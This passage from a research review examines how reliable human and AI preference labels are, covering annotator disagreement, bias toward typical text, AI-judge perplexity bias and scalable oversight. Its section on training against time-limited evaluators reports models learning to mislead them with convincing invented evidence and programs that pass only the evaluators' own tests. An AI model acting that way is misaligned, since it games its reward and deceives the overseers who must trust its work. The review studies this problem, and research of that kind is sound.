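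This doesn't answer the question for other selection rules. The reward models in the test each output a single score, so it can't show whether pairs with a high ensemble spread are more contested. Disagreement is somewhat predictable from the text. Reward models that Zhang and colleagues designed to predict the spread of opinion separated contested from uncontested pairs 58–65% of the time. A selection rule that tracks the same features of the text could therefore pick more contested pairs, even if it wasn't designed to.

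### Agreement and the quality gap

People should agree more when one response is much better than the other. If they do, selection rules that look for near ties will lower agreement even among competent, careful labelers. A small comparison in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) fits this expectation. Trained in-house experts and annotators hired from the general public judged the same 209 response pairs. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and chose opposite winners on only 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

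The groups disagreed much more often about whether there was a difference than about which response was better, so it matters whether the labeling form allows ties. If both groups had been required to choose a winner and had flipped a coin whenever they would have called a tie, opposite verdicts would have risen from 4.5% to at least 17%, with no change in how well anyone understood the responses.

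The annotation forms for NVIDIA's HelpSteer series have no tie option. Annotators say that one response is slightly better, better or much better than the other, and their answers become numbers from −3 to 3, excluding 0. The usual measure of agreement on this scale is weighted kappa, which penalizes disagreements by the square of their size. If two annotators prefer different responses and both say "much better", they are six points apart. Their disagreement counts nine times as much as if both had said "slightly better", which would put them two points apart.

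The published values vary enormously, mostly because some datasets report agreement before filtering the labels and others after:

| Dataset | Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | All | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2, preferences inferred from separate ratings | All | 0.39 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | All | 0.49 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Three closest labels per pair, without pairs on which these still differ by more than two points | 0.84 |
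| HelpSteer2-Preference | The same, also without pairs whose average rounds to zero | 0.88 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Three closest labels per pair, without pairs on which these still differ by more than two points | 0.89 |

The first two values come from Zhang and colleagues, the next three from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), and the last from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

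Filtering makes sense if the goal is a clean training set, but agreement after filtering is a poor measure of how reliable the original labels were. If three annotators ignored the responses and picked from the six options at random, their agreement before filtering would be zero. Keeping only the pairs on which all three labels lie within two points of each other would raise weighted kappa to about 0.8, so a value above 0.8 after such a filter is not evidence of careful labeling. The actual HelpSteer2 annotators did far better than random. Their agreement before filtering was 0.49, and the filter removed only 10% of their pairs, whereas it would remove 72% of the random ones.

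The same filter undermines seemingly direct evidence on preference strength. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, held out one annotator's label for each HelpSteer3 pair and compared it with the others' labels only when the others all favored the same response. The held-out annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time when their average preference was slight and 100% of the time when it was stronger.

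The filter guarantees that 100% figure. If one annotator says that response A is better and another says that B is slightly better, their labels are three points apart, so the filter excludes the pair. In the pairs that remain, annotators disagree about the winner only when two call one response slightly better and the third calls the other slightly better. The figures therefore can't show how quickly agreement rises with the quality gap in unfiltered labels.

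A forced choice between similar responses can still produce useful labels. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5 before comparing the two. They still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where both responses had the same overall rating, so pairs that tie on a coarse scale often don't tie in a direct comparison. But Wang, Bukharin and colleagues discard the 22% of samples with an average preference of zero, on the grounds that they would add noise to the reward model's training. An active rule that seeks out near ties would presumably collect many more pairs of the kind they discard.

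### Taste and error

Lower agreement is a problem for accuracy only to the extent that people are making mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tried to find out how often this happens by reading samples of the diverging pairs and noting possible causes of disagreement, sometimes more than one per pair. The most common was a difference in length, noted in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting was noted in 20% and 32%, requests with several reasonable interpretations in 20% and 22%, and factual errors or garbled output in 14% and 24%.

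They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than labeling mistakes. This seems broadly right, but it probably understates error, because they read the pairs without observing the annotators. If one response is long and contains a subtle mistake, and the other is short and correct, an annotator who misses the mistake and picks the long one looks like someone who prefers detail. The categories are also partly a matter of judgment. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappa was just under 0.6.

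Three or four labels per pair are also too few to show what kind of disagreement a pair produces. If 60% of people prefer response A, three random annotators will be unanimous 28% of the time. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 labels for each of 500 response pairs and 750 single responses. Annotators often disagreed about which response was better, and on some pairs their answers were spread almost evenly across all the options. Much of this disagreement is presumably a matter of taste, because the prompts were open-ended requests with no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time.

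Jiang and colleagues also compared the average human rating with scores from reward models, AI judges and language models. The scores correlated less with human ratings for responses of similar quality and for responses that divided the annotators. The researchers interpret this as poor calibration, but a narrower range of quality lowers a correlation even if the scoring is just as precise. For example, if true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and a judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.75, the judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.80. Among responses with half the spread in quality, errors of the same size give a correlation of only 0.55. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes Jiang and colleagues' better-known claim that different models give very similar responses to open-ended prompts, but its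 criticisms concern the models' outputs, not the human labels.

Repeat labels from the same person can put a number on the split between taste and error. Suppose each annotator has a stable preference about a pair but sometimes gives the wrong label by accident, at the same rate for everyone. Let s be how often people contradict their own earlier label, and b how often two different people disagree. Then

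share of people-pairs with opposite stable preferences = (b − s) / (1 − 2s)

If two people disagree on 35% of response pairs, and each contradicts themselves on 20% when labeling the same pairs again, their stable preferences differ on 25% of pairs. If each contradicts themselves on 35%, their stable preferences don't differ on any pairs, and all the disagreement is accidental. This calculation counts any stable difference as a preference, even one caused by a false belief that someone holds consistently.

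*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how consistent people are. It uses cases from two datasets in which the same annotator rated identical or very similar items. One dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. When an annotator rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0.

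In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which an annotator had rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They attributed 57% of these to the annotator having no real opinion. For example, one person scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 32%, the annotator seemed to be weighing different considerations each time. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, and the explanations are the researchers' interpretations.

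A comparison may well be more stable than a rating. If someone's scores for two responses drift together by 30 points from one day to the next, they can still prefer the same response both days. The PRISM and PluriHarms results therefore don't give a value of s for response pairs.

Annotators with above-median inconsistency also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the others did, which looks more like a shared bias than random error. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

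It is less clear that the verdicts improved. An annotator who gives nearly everything a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the scale. Removing the same number of annotators at random would also flip some close votes. If the lenient annotators sincerely held a different view of harm, filtering them out would remove real disagreement along with noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered labels would be better.

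## Do labelers mark responses down for being unfamiliar?

Agreement figures can't reveal a shared bias against unfamiliar text, so researchers need a measure of how typical each response is and separate evidence of how good it is. Labelers favor typical responses in most datasets researchers have checked. It is much less clear how much of this preference is bias, because improbable text is often worse.

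### Typicality in the HelpSteer ratings

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, made the most direct attempt to separate typicality from quality. They start from psychology: people tend to like things more after seeing them often, and they judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better. If annotators bring these habits to their labels, the reward that the labels imply has two main parts:

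r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

x is the request, y is the response, and r_true is how useful the response really is. π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a pretrained language model gives the response, so its logarithm measures typicality. The noise term ε(x) is the same for every response to a request, so it cancels when two of them are compared. If α is positive, labelers favor the more probable of two equally useful responses, while an α of zero means they care only about usefulness.

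To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They collected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. For each response, they computed the average log-probability per token under two large pretrained models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to predict which response had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

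The unit of α is one natural-log unit, or nat, of average log-probability per token. If one response is a nat less typical than another, its tokens are on average 2.7 times less probable. The odds ratios in the paper imply that the difference in typicality between paired responses has a standard deviation of about 0.6 nats. A response that is less typical than its rival by that much has about a 41% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

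Suppose an unusual response is better than a plain one by 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale, but one nat less typical. Unbiased labelers would pick it 62% of the time. With α = 0.57, the gap becomes 0.5 − 0.57 = −0.07, and they pick it 48% of the time. One nat is a large difference for HelpSteer, though. At 0.6 nats, labelers would pick the better response 54% of the time.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also ran the fit on all 28,283 pairs of responses that shared a prompt, adding the difference in correctness as a second predictor. This gave slightly lower values of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

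Their check on other data is weaker. They drew 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and counted how often the preferred response was also the more probable one, using five smaller pretrained models to measure probability. Across datasets and models, this happened in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. The rate was lowest for a set of Reddit summaries compared by people, at 52% to 56% depending on the model, and the bottom of that range is within sampling error of 50%. Only two of the four datasets test human annotators alone, because GPT-4 labeled one and another has labels from mixed sources. Most of the datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so the check doesn't hold correctness fixed, and unbiased labelers would also prefer the more probable response more than half the time if more probable responses are usually better.

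### Why the bias would narrow a model's output

Zhang, Yu and colleagues use the model to explain mode collapse, the tendency of trained models to repeat a few stock answers. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the pretrained model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The quantity to maximize is therefore the average, over the policy's own responses, of

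r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

At the best policy, this expression has the same value for every response. If it were higher for one of them, shifting a little probability to that response would raise the average. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The typicality term in r contributes exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. The two powers of π_ref combine:

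π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

Any α above zero raises the exponent above one, which shifts probability toward the responses that were already most likely. Suppose a pretrained model knows four equally funny jokes about coffee and tells them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. If α is zero, training doesn't change these shares. If α/β is 4, the exponent is 5, and the shares become 79%, 19%, 2% and less than 0.1%.

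The estimate of α, 0.57, can't be used directly in this exponent, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response and the estimate uses the average per token. For a response of T tokens, the exponent is 1 + α/(βT). With β = 0.1 and 200 tokens, that is 1.03, whereas ignoring the units would give 6.7. The bias can still have a large effect. If two equally useful responses differ by 0.6 nats per token, it multiplies the odds in favor of the more typical one by exp(0.57 × 0.6 / 0.1), or about 31, on top of any preference the pretrained model already had. So the argument still holds after this correction, but the amount of sharpening depends on the response's length.

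The proposed remedy, Verbalized Sampling, is a prompt that asks for several responses with a probability for each. A model told the same joke about a fork in the road each of the five times it was asked for a joke about cars, but told five different ones when asked for five jokes with their probabilities. The prompt increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. This shows trained models can still produce varied answers, but the prompt might work just as well if something other than annotators had caused the narrowing.

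Models may also lose diversity for reasons other than labelers' preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reviews evidence that some models lose most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning, when the model imitates example answers and no preference labels are involved. The paper's own experiments show that models can also be too varied. The four models it tested on a set of programming problems initially ranged from less diverse to more diverse than human solutions.

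Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured the narrowing stage by stage in two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The model from each stage wrote short stories, and a pretrained model from the other family scored how surprising they were. Zephyr's stories were 25% less surprising per token than those of its pretrained version after supervised fine-tuning, and 24% less surprising after preference training. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9% and 7%. By this measure, preference labels added nothing to the narrowing. But when each family's own final model scored the stories, relative to the family's pretrained model, they kept getting more familiar during preference training. The labels may therefore have pushed each family toward its own patterns without making its text more predictable to the other family's model.

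### Improbable text is often worse

The HelpSteer estimate mixes bias with real differences in quality, because responses with the same correctness rating often differ in other ways that affect how good they are. For example, two explanations of how vaccines work might both be correct, but one switches tense halfway through, repeats the question and trails off into another language. A pretrained model gives that one a lower probability, and an annotator should rate it less helpful. If quality that the correctness rating misses rises by κ for each nat of typicality, the fitted coefficient is roughly α + κ, and the data can't separate the two terms.

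The published figures give some evidence of such a link between probability and quality. For all 28,283 pairs, the odds ratios imply that differences in typicality have a standard deviation of about 1.3 nats, twice as large as in the pairs matched on correctness. If typicality were unrelated to correctness, the spread would be about the same in both groups. The most likely reason for the difference is that some responses are both very improbable and wrong.

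Both ratings also came from the same annotators, which could distort the estimate in either direction. An annotator who dislikes odd wording may mark the response down for correctness too. The odd response in a matched pair would then be the more correct one, and the estimate would understate the bias. Annotators also miss errors. If improbable responses contain more errors that annotators missed when rating correctness but partly caught when rating helpfulness, matched responses would still differ in correctness, and the estimate would overstate the bias.

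Nik Khah and Bahreini ran into the same problem when they tried to build pairs of stories that differed only in how predictable they were. They generated the stories with the final Zephyr model, and telling it to write a response with a probability below 10% didn't make them less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3, which makes the model pick improbable words more often, made the stories 0.77 nats per token more surprising on average. Pairing ordinary stories that already differed in predictability gave a gap of about 0.18 nats.

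The two researchers then read eight pairs made by the last two methods, without knowing which story was which. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones. In one low-scoring story, a map shows a river, and the next line says the river hasn't existed for centuries. The researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs, both as the better story and as the more creative one. Eight pairs is a very small sample, and four of them were deliberately extreme. But a labeler who chose the more predictable story in those pairs would usually have made a sensible choice.

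Better evidence comes from professional writers. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 of them read passages closely and judge whether individual expressions made sense by themselves, made sense in context, and were novel. An expression that met all three criteria counted as creative. Half of the 100 passages in the main set came from *New Yorker* fiction and half from two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2. The researchers also measured how rare each expression's word sequences were in the models' training data, which contain trillions of tokens.

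These readers were more likely to judge rarer expressions creative, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation of rarity, so they did not dislike unusual text in general. But in about 91% of judgments on the rarest quarter of expressions, they did not find the expression creative. One rejected phrase, from a smaller follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, describes "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs."

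Rarity had no effect on whether the writers thought an expression fit its context in the human passages, but in the AI passages they judged rare expressions to fit less well. Each standard deviation of rarity cut the odds of a good fit by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2. If the writers had simply disliked rare wording, they should have marked it down in the human passages too. It is more likely that the models' rare expressions were often mistakes. The HelpSteer responses also came from language models, so some of the estimated α probably reflects similar mistakes. However, the writers were experts looking for originality, and ordinary annotators may be less tolerant of it.

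Predictable text can also be worse. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) scored stories with a reward model trained on expert preferences. More predictable continuations tended to score slightly lower, with an average correlation of about −0.11 for human text and −0.08 for model text. On one of its datasets, scores for human text usually peaked at moderate uncertainty. A single α can't represent such a peak because it adds the same bonus for each extra nat of typicality.

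The 0.57 probably overstates the bias, but some would likely remain after removing the real defects. None of these studies tested this directly by showing annotators the same content in both plain and unusual wording.

### How expert reviewers treat novel research

Scientists who review research proposals face a similar task. They judge work that is unfamiliar in substance as well as in wording, and critics have often complained that reviewers favor safe projects.

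*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in a real grant competition at a US medical school, which drew 150 proposals on endocrine-related disease. The researchers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 reviewers, who scored them from 1 to 10 for likely impact, giving 2,130 scores in total. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them. A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers.

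The predicted score was 2.67 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel, after controlling for the topic, the applicant's publication record and the proposal's format. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a bit more novelty raised the score.

Reviewers disagreed no more about the novel proposals than about the others, so if the result is a mistake, it looks like a shared bias rather than random error. But Boudreau and colleagues never observed how good the proposals were, and they acknowledge that very novel projects may have worse prospects. The estimate also uses only the 689 scores for which the controls were available. Novelty varies only between proposals, and at about 14 reviewers per proposal, those scores cover roughly 50 proposals.

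The experiment also measured how far each proposal was from the reviewer's own field, which had the opposite effect to novelty. Reviewers whose publications were furthest from a proposal's topic scored it about 0.9 points higher than the closest reviewers did. Reviewers were assigned at random, so this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the novelty result. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more flaws. Scientists evidently don't mark work down just because they know little about its subject, although they did give lower scores to ideas that were new to everyone.

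Results from other parts of science conflict. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) studied submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, measuring a manuscript's novelty by how unusual its combination of cited journals was. More novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even when reviewers were similarly enthusiastic about them, which suggests that editors may have valued novelty itself. Unlike journals, which receive finished work, grant panels have to predict whether an idea will succeed, which is harder when the idea is new.

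*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined grant renewal decisions at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates on all four of the paper's measures of risk, one of which is how much the work stands out from its field. The penalty tended to be larger for more novel research.

AI writing tools may add to this pattern. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that proposals showing more language model involvement are less distinctive and more likely to win NIH funding. The researchers don't know why. Reviewers might favor familiar ideas, or the tools might just make proposals clearer.

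This evidence makes it plausible that labelers share a tendency to mark down very new ideas, at least when nobody can yet check whether the ideas work. It is weaker evidence about responses that are strangely worded but have answers that are easy to verify.

### AI judges and predictable text

An AI judge is a language model, so researchers can directly measure how well it predicts the text it is judging. They usually report perplexity, which is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token. Lower perplexity means the text is more typical for that judge.

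*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used this measure to explain why judges seem to favor their own writing. The data came from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers to a question. As judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred a rival's. The researchers take the difference, 52 percentage points, as the size of GPT-4's bias toward itself.

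That number partly reflects how strong GPT-4 was compared with its rivals, since people preferred its response in 88% of these comparisons. If GPT-4's response were truly better 95% of the time and people picked the wrong one 10% of the time, about two thirds of the pairs in which people preferred the rival would be human mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with people 99% of the time when they preferred GPT-4 and only 32% of the time when they preferred the rival, and the difference of 0.67 would be counted as "bias".

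The perplexity results don't depend on this measure. Wataoka and colleagues grouped response pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared how often judges and people preferred a given response. Four of the six open models they tested favored low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did. For most of the six, the pattern was similar whether or not the judge had written one of the responses. This suggests that a judge favors its own text because that text is more predictable to it. Perplexity also affected the preferences of several Llama models more than it affected people's, although those models had written none of the responses.

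GPT-4's perplexities were not available, so the explanation remains untested on the judge with the largest measured self-preference. All of these models are now old. The study uses human choices as the benchmark, so it can't show which side was wrong when judges and people differed. If improbable text contains errors that people overlook, even a good judge would favor low-perplexity text more than people do.

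Perplexity leaves much of a judge's behavior unexplained. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had a judge compare answers in different languages and found correlations of −0.3 to −0.4 between its preference and the difference in log-perplexity, which means perplexity accounts for 9–16% of the variation. At the same perplexity difference, the judge was more likely to pick an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one, so the predictability of the text does not fully explain its preference for English.

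### Does training teach judges to prefer predictable stories?

Post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, made the OLMo-2 and Zephyr models write more predictably. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked whether post-training also made them favor predictable writing as judges. If so, a judge might penalize the responses that an active method is supposed to explore.

The researchers used every training stage of both model families as a judge, seven in all. Each judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family, in both display orders. The researchers measured the probabilities each judge gave to "A" and "B" as the next token, which also works for pretrained models that can't follow instructions. They then estimated how much these probabilities changed as one story became more predictable than the other, holding the difference in length fixed.

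When asked which story was better, the three post-trained OLMo-2 judges moved 5–7 percentage points toward the more predictable story for each nat of difference. The pretrained version already moved 6 points. Zephyr's judges moved 2–8 points toward the less predictable story. For the human annotators, an α of 0.57 in the HelpSteer ratings means about 14 points per nat for an otherwise even pair. The texts and scoring models differ, but the AI judges' lean toward predictable text, if it exists at all, looks small compared with the human annotators'.

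Training added little to the judges' preference for the more predictable story. No post-trained judge's estimated preference was even one percentage point higher than its pretrained version's. These estimates are uncertain because there were only ten story prompts, so Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated a one-sided 95% upper bound on the increase. The bound was 2.7 points on a typical pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

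This doesn't contradict Wataoka and colleagues. The bound limits only how much preference post-training adds, so a judge may already have had one, and it covers only two families of small models judging fiction. The pairs also mixed stories from different stages of training, so a preference for the later stages' writing could hide a preference for predictability or be mistaken for one. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore make no claim about whether the judges favor or penalize predictable stories overall.

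The wording of the question affected the results far more than training did. Before measuring preferences, the researchers checked whether each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. The table shows how often each judge chose the intact story in 60 pairs.

| Judge | "Which is more creative?" | "Which is better?" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, pretrained | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 97% |
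| OLMo-2, preference training | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, pretrained | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, supervised fine-tuning | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, preference training (final) | 40% | 98% |

Every post-trained judge failed when the question was about creativity. Most answered "A" in both display orders, whatever the text was. Zephyr's fine-tuned model instead preferred the scrambled words 87% of the time, with nearly all of its probability on the two answer letters. Nik Khah and Bahreini think the model treated "creative" as "unusual", with no minimum standard of quality. A pipeline that used this judge to pick the more creative response would reward text for being unfamiliar, which is the opposite of typicality bias and just as harmful.

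Switching to "better" fixed this problem, but when one of the two stories answered a different prompt, the judges still picked the right one only 50–70% of the time. Results from judges this weak are little evidence of how current frontier models would do, but the scrambled-text check is easy enough to run on any judge before using it to label unusual responses.

### Familiar but wrong images

Image evaluation allows a cleaner test, because researchers can make the less typical option the correct one. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, built 45,400 such pairs of AI-generated images. One prompt describes an animal beside a pond with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but depicts the branch incorrectly. The researchers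 define prototypicality bias as scoring the typical but wrong image at least as high as the correct one.

The pairs cover animals, objects and people. Six annotators judged 900 of them, and the majority chose the correct image 91% of the time for animals, 86% for people and 82% for objects. CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well an image matches a text, chose it only 25–32% of the time. An evaluator that missed the wrong detail and had no preference for typical subjects would be right about half the time, so a score that far below 50% means the metric favored the familiar subject. The two sets of images were nearly identical in technical quality, so the kind of defects that make the text studies hard to interpret can't explain this result.

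GPT-5 chose correctly 51–56% of the time, much less often than the annotators. But this is weaker evidence of a preference for typical images, because a judge that often missed the extra branch would score about the same. The test also counts ties as failures, so a judge that gave both images 9 out of 10 would be marked wrong despite favoring neither. The annotators compared the two images side by side and could answer that neither was better.

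Roy and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 12,000 similar pairs, and its accuracy rose to 91–98%. They take its kappa of only about 0.2 with the human majority as a sign of limited agreement with people, but kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when almost all the labels are the same. For animals, chance agreement is about 87%, so a kappa of 0.18 corresponds to raw agreement of about 89%.

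The annotators mislabeled 9–18% of the pairs, but not all of these errors can count as bias toward the familiar, since some people would miscount branches behind a cat or a cockroach. These annotators also had an explicit requirement to check. HelpSteer's annotators rated overall helpfulness, so a response's familiarity could influence their labels much more.

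## Do labelers judge worse when a response exceeds their competence?

Yes, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for typicality bias. People and AI judges make more mistakes on responses they can't check, and they often approve wrong responses that look right. A trusted reference answer removes much of the problem when a question has one correct answer.

This question is part of a wider problem that researchers call scalable oversight, which is how to supervise a model whose work the supervisor can't fully check. The problem matters for preference labels because training rewards whatever labelers approve. When a model writes proofs or programs that are too hard for its labelers to check, their approval is weak evidence that the work is good. Labelers may lack the necessary knowledge, or just the time or the right documents. An experienced programmer with ten minutes can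 miss a bug that they would find in an hour.

A familiar response can be hard to check, and a strange one can be easy:

| | Easy for most labelers to check | Hard for most labelers to check |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | "A week has 168 hours, because 7 × 24 = 168." | A neat, textbook-style proof that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n |
| Unusual | A limerick that gives the prime factors of 221 as 13 and 17 | A plan for making a drug through a reaction that no chemist has tried |

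The proof must be wrong, but the formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, so a labeler who tries ten small numbers will find ten primes. The first failure is n = 40, which gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. A mathematician would probably try n = 41, which makes every term divisible by 41. The limerick looks much stranger, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 13 × 17 is 221. Filtering out improbable text to protect labelers would therefore remove the limerick and keep the proof.

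### Assertive wording hides factual errors

Labelers who can't easily check the content of a response may judge it by its tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by giving language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the responses for several kinds of error, and the researchers carefully annotated 300 of the responses to estimate the true error rates.

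The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in responses written without special instructions. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious responses, apparently because those responses were shorter and made fewer claims.

Agreement between crowdworkers would not have revealed the problem. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, their chance-corrected agreement on factual errors was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues consider good, although it was the lowest value for any error type. Agreement was highest, at 0.94, on whether the model had refused to answer, which anyone can judge without the knowledge or research needed to find a factual error.

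Ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings, since good answers may also sound more confident. The comparison of error counts is stronger evidence because it compares the crowdworkers' judgments with the researchers' more careful annotations of the same responses, though the researchers acknowledge that their annotations are imperfect.

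### Training against evaluators who are short of time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what happens when a model trains on approval from people who miss errors. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around fifteen minutes to read. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could run it and write their own tests.

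The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or students, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They earned more for correct judgments. They judged outputs from each model before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
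|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models barely improved at the tasks. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin flip. More labels would not fix that, because if each evaluator were right 41.5% of the time on every question, with independent mistakes, a majority of three would be right only 37% of the time.

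This can happen even if the model has no intention to deceive. Suppose it writes 100 wrong answers. Sixty contain obvious errors, which labelers miss 10% of the time, and forty contain subtle errors, which they miss 70% of the time. Labelers approve 6 + 28 = 34 of the answers. If training makes the model write wrong answers in the same proportions as those 34, labelers will approve 59% of its wrong answers instead of 34%. They are as good as before at catching each kind of error, but a smaller share of the model's errors are now obvious.

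The outputs that Wen and colleagues examined fit this account. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its error was easier to find.

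The result for programs follows partly from how the reward was designed. The reward was a stand-in for human approval, based on a pilot in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, and a model trained only on simple tests will learn to pass them. The second row is closer to ordinary practice, since its reward model learned from general chatbot preferences. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and those models misled evaluators far less often, which supports the idea that the flawed reward caused the problem. The models had only 7 billion parameters and are now old, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

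A similar effect can appear without any training. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a model revise its responses to prompts with explicit constraints, using feedback from an AI judge that couldn't see the task. The share of constraints satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise but gave it no feedback, the share reached 87%.

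### Experts and non-experts

Expertise helps, but experts often disagree with one another on difficult work. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for operational planning, reports an average kappa of 0.43 between pairs of experts. The best AI judge reached 0.54 against the majority of experts, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a majority is a more reliable standard than one person. If three experts judged each item, with independent mistakes and equal numbers of passes and fails, a fourth expert of the same ability would have a kappa of about 0.55 with their majority, so the judge was roughly as good as one more expert.

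Experts sometimes disagree about standards rather than facts. In one essay from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), which covers the Thai bar exam, a candidate left out a relevant section of the law. One examiner called that section decisive and gave the answer 1, while two others gave it 7 and 8. Three AI judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The AI judges agreed much more closely than the examiners, but their agreement doesn't show how many points the answer should lose for the omission. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that agreement with people is a poor test of an AI judge if the human judgments are unsound.

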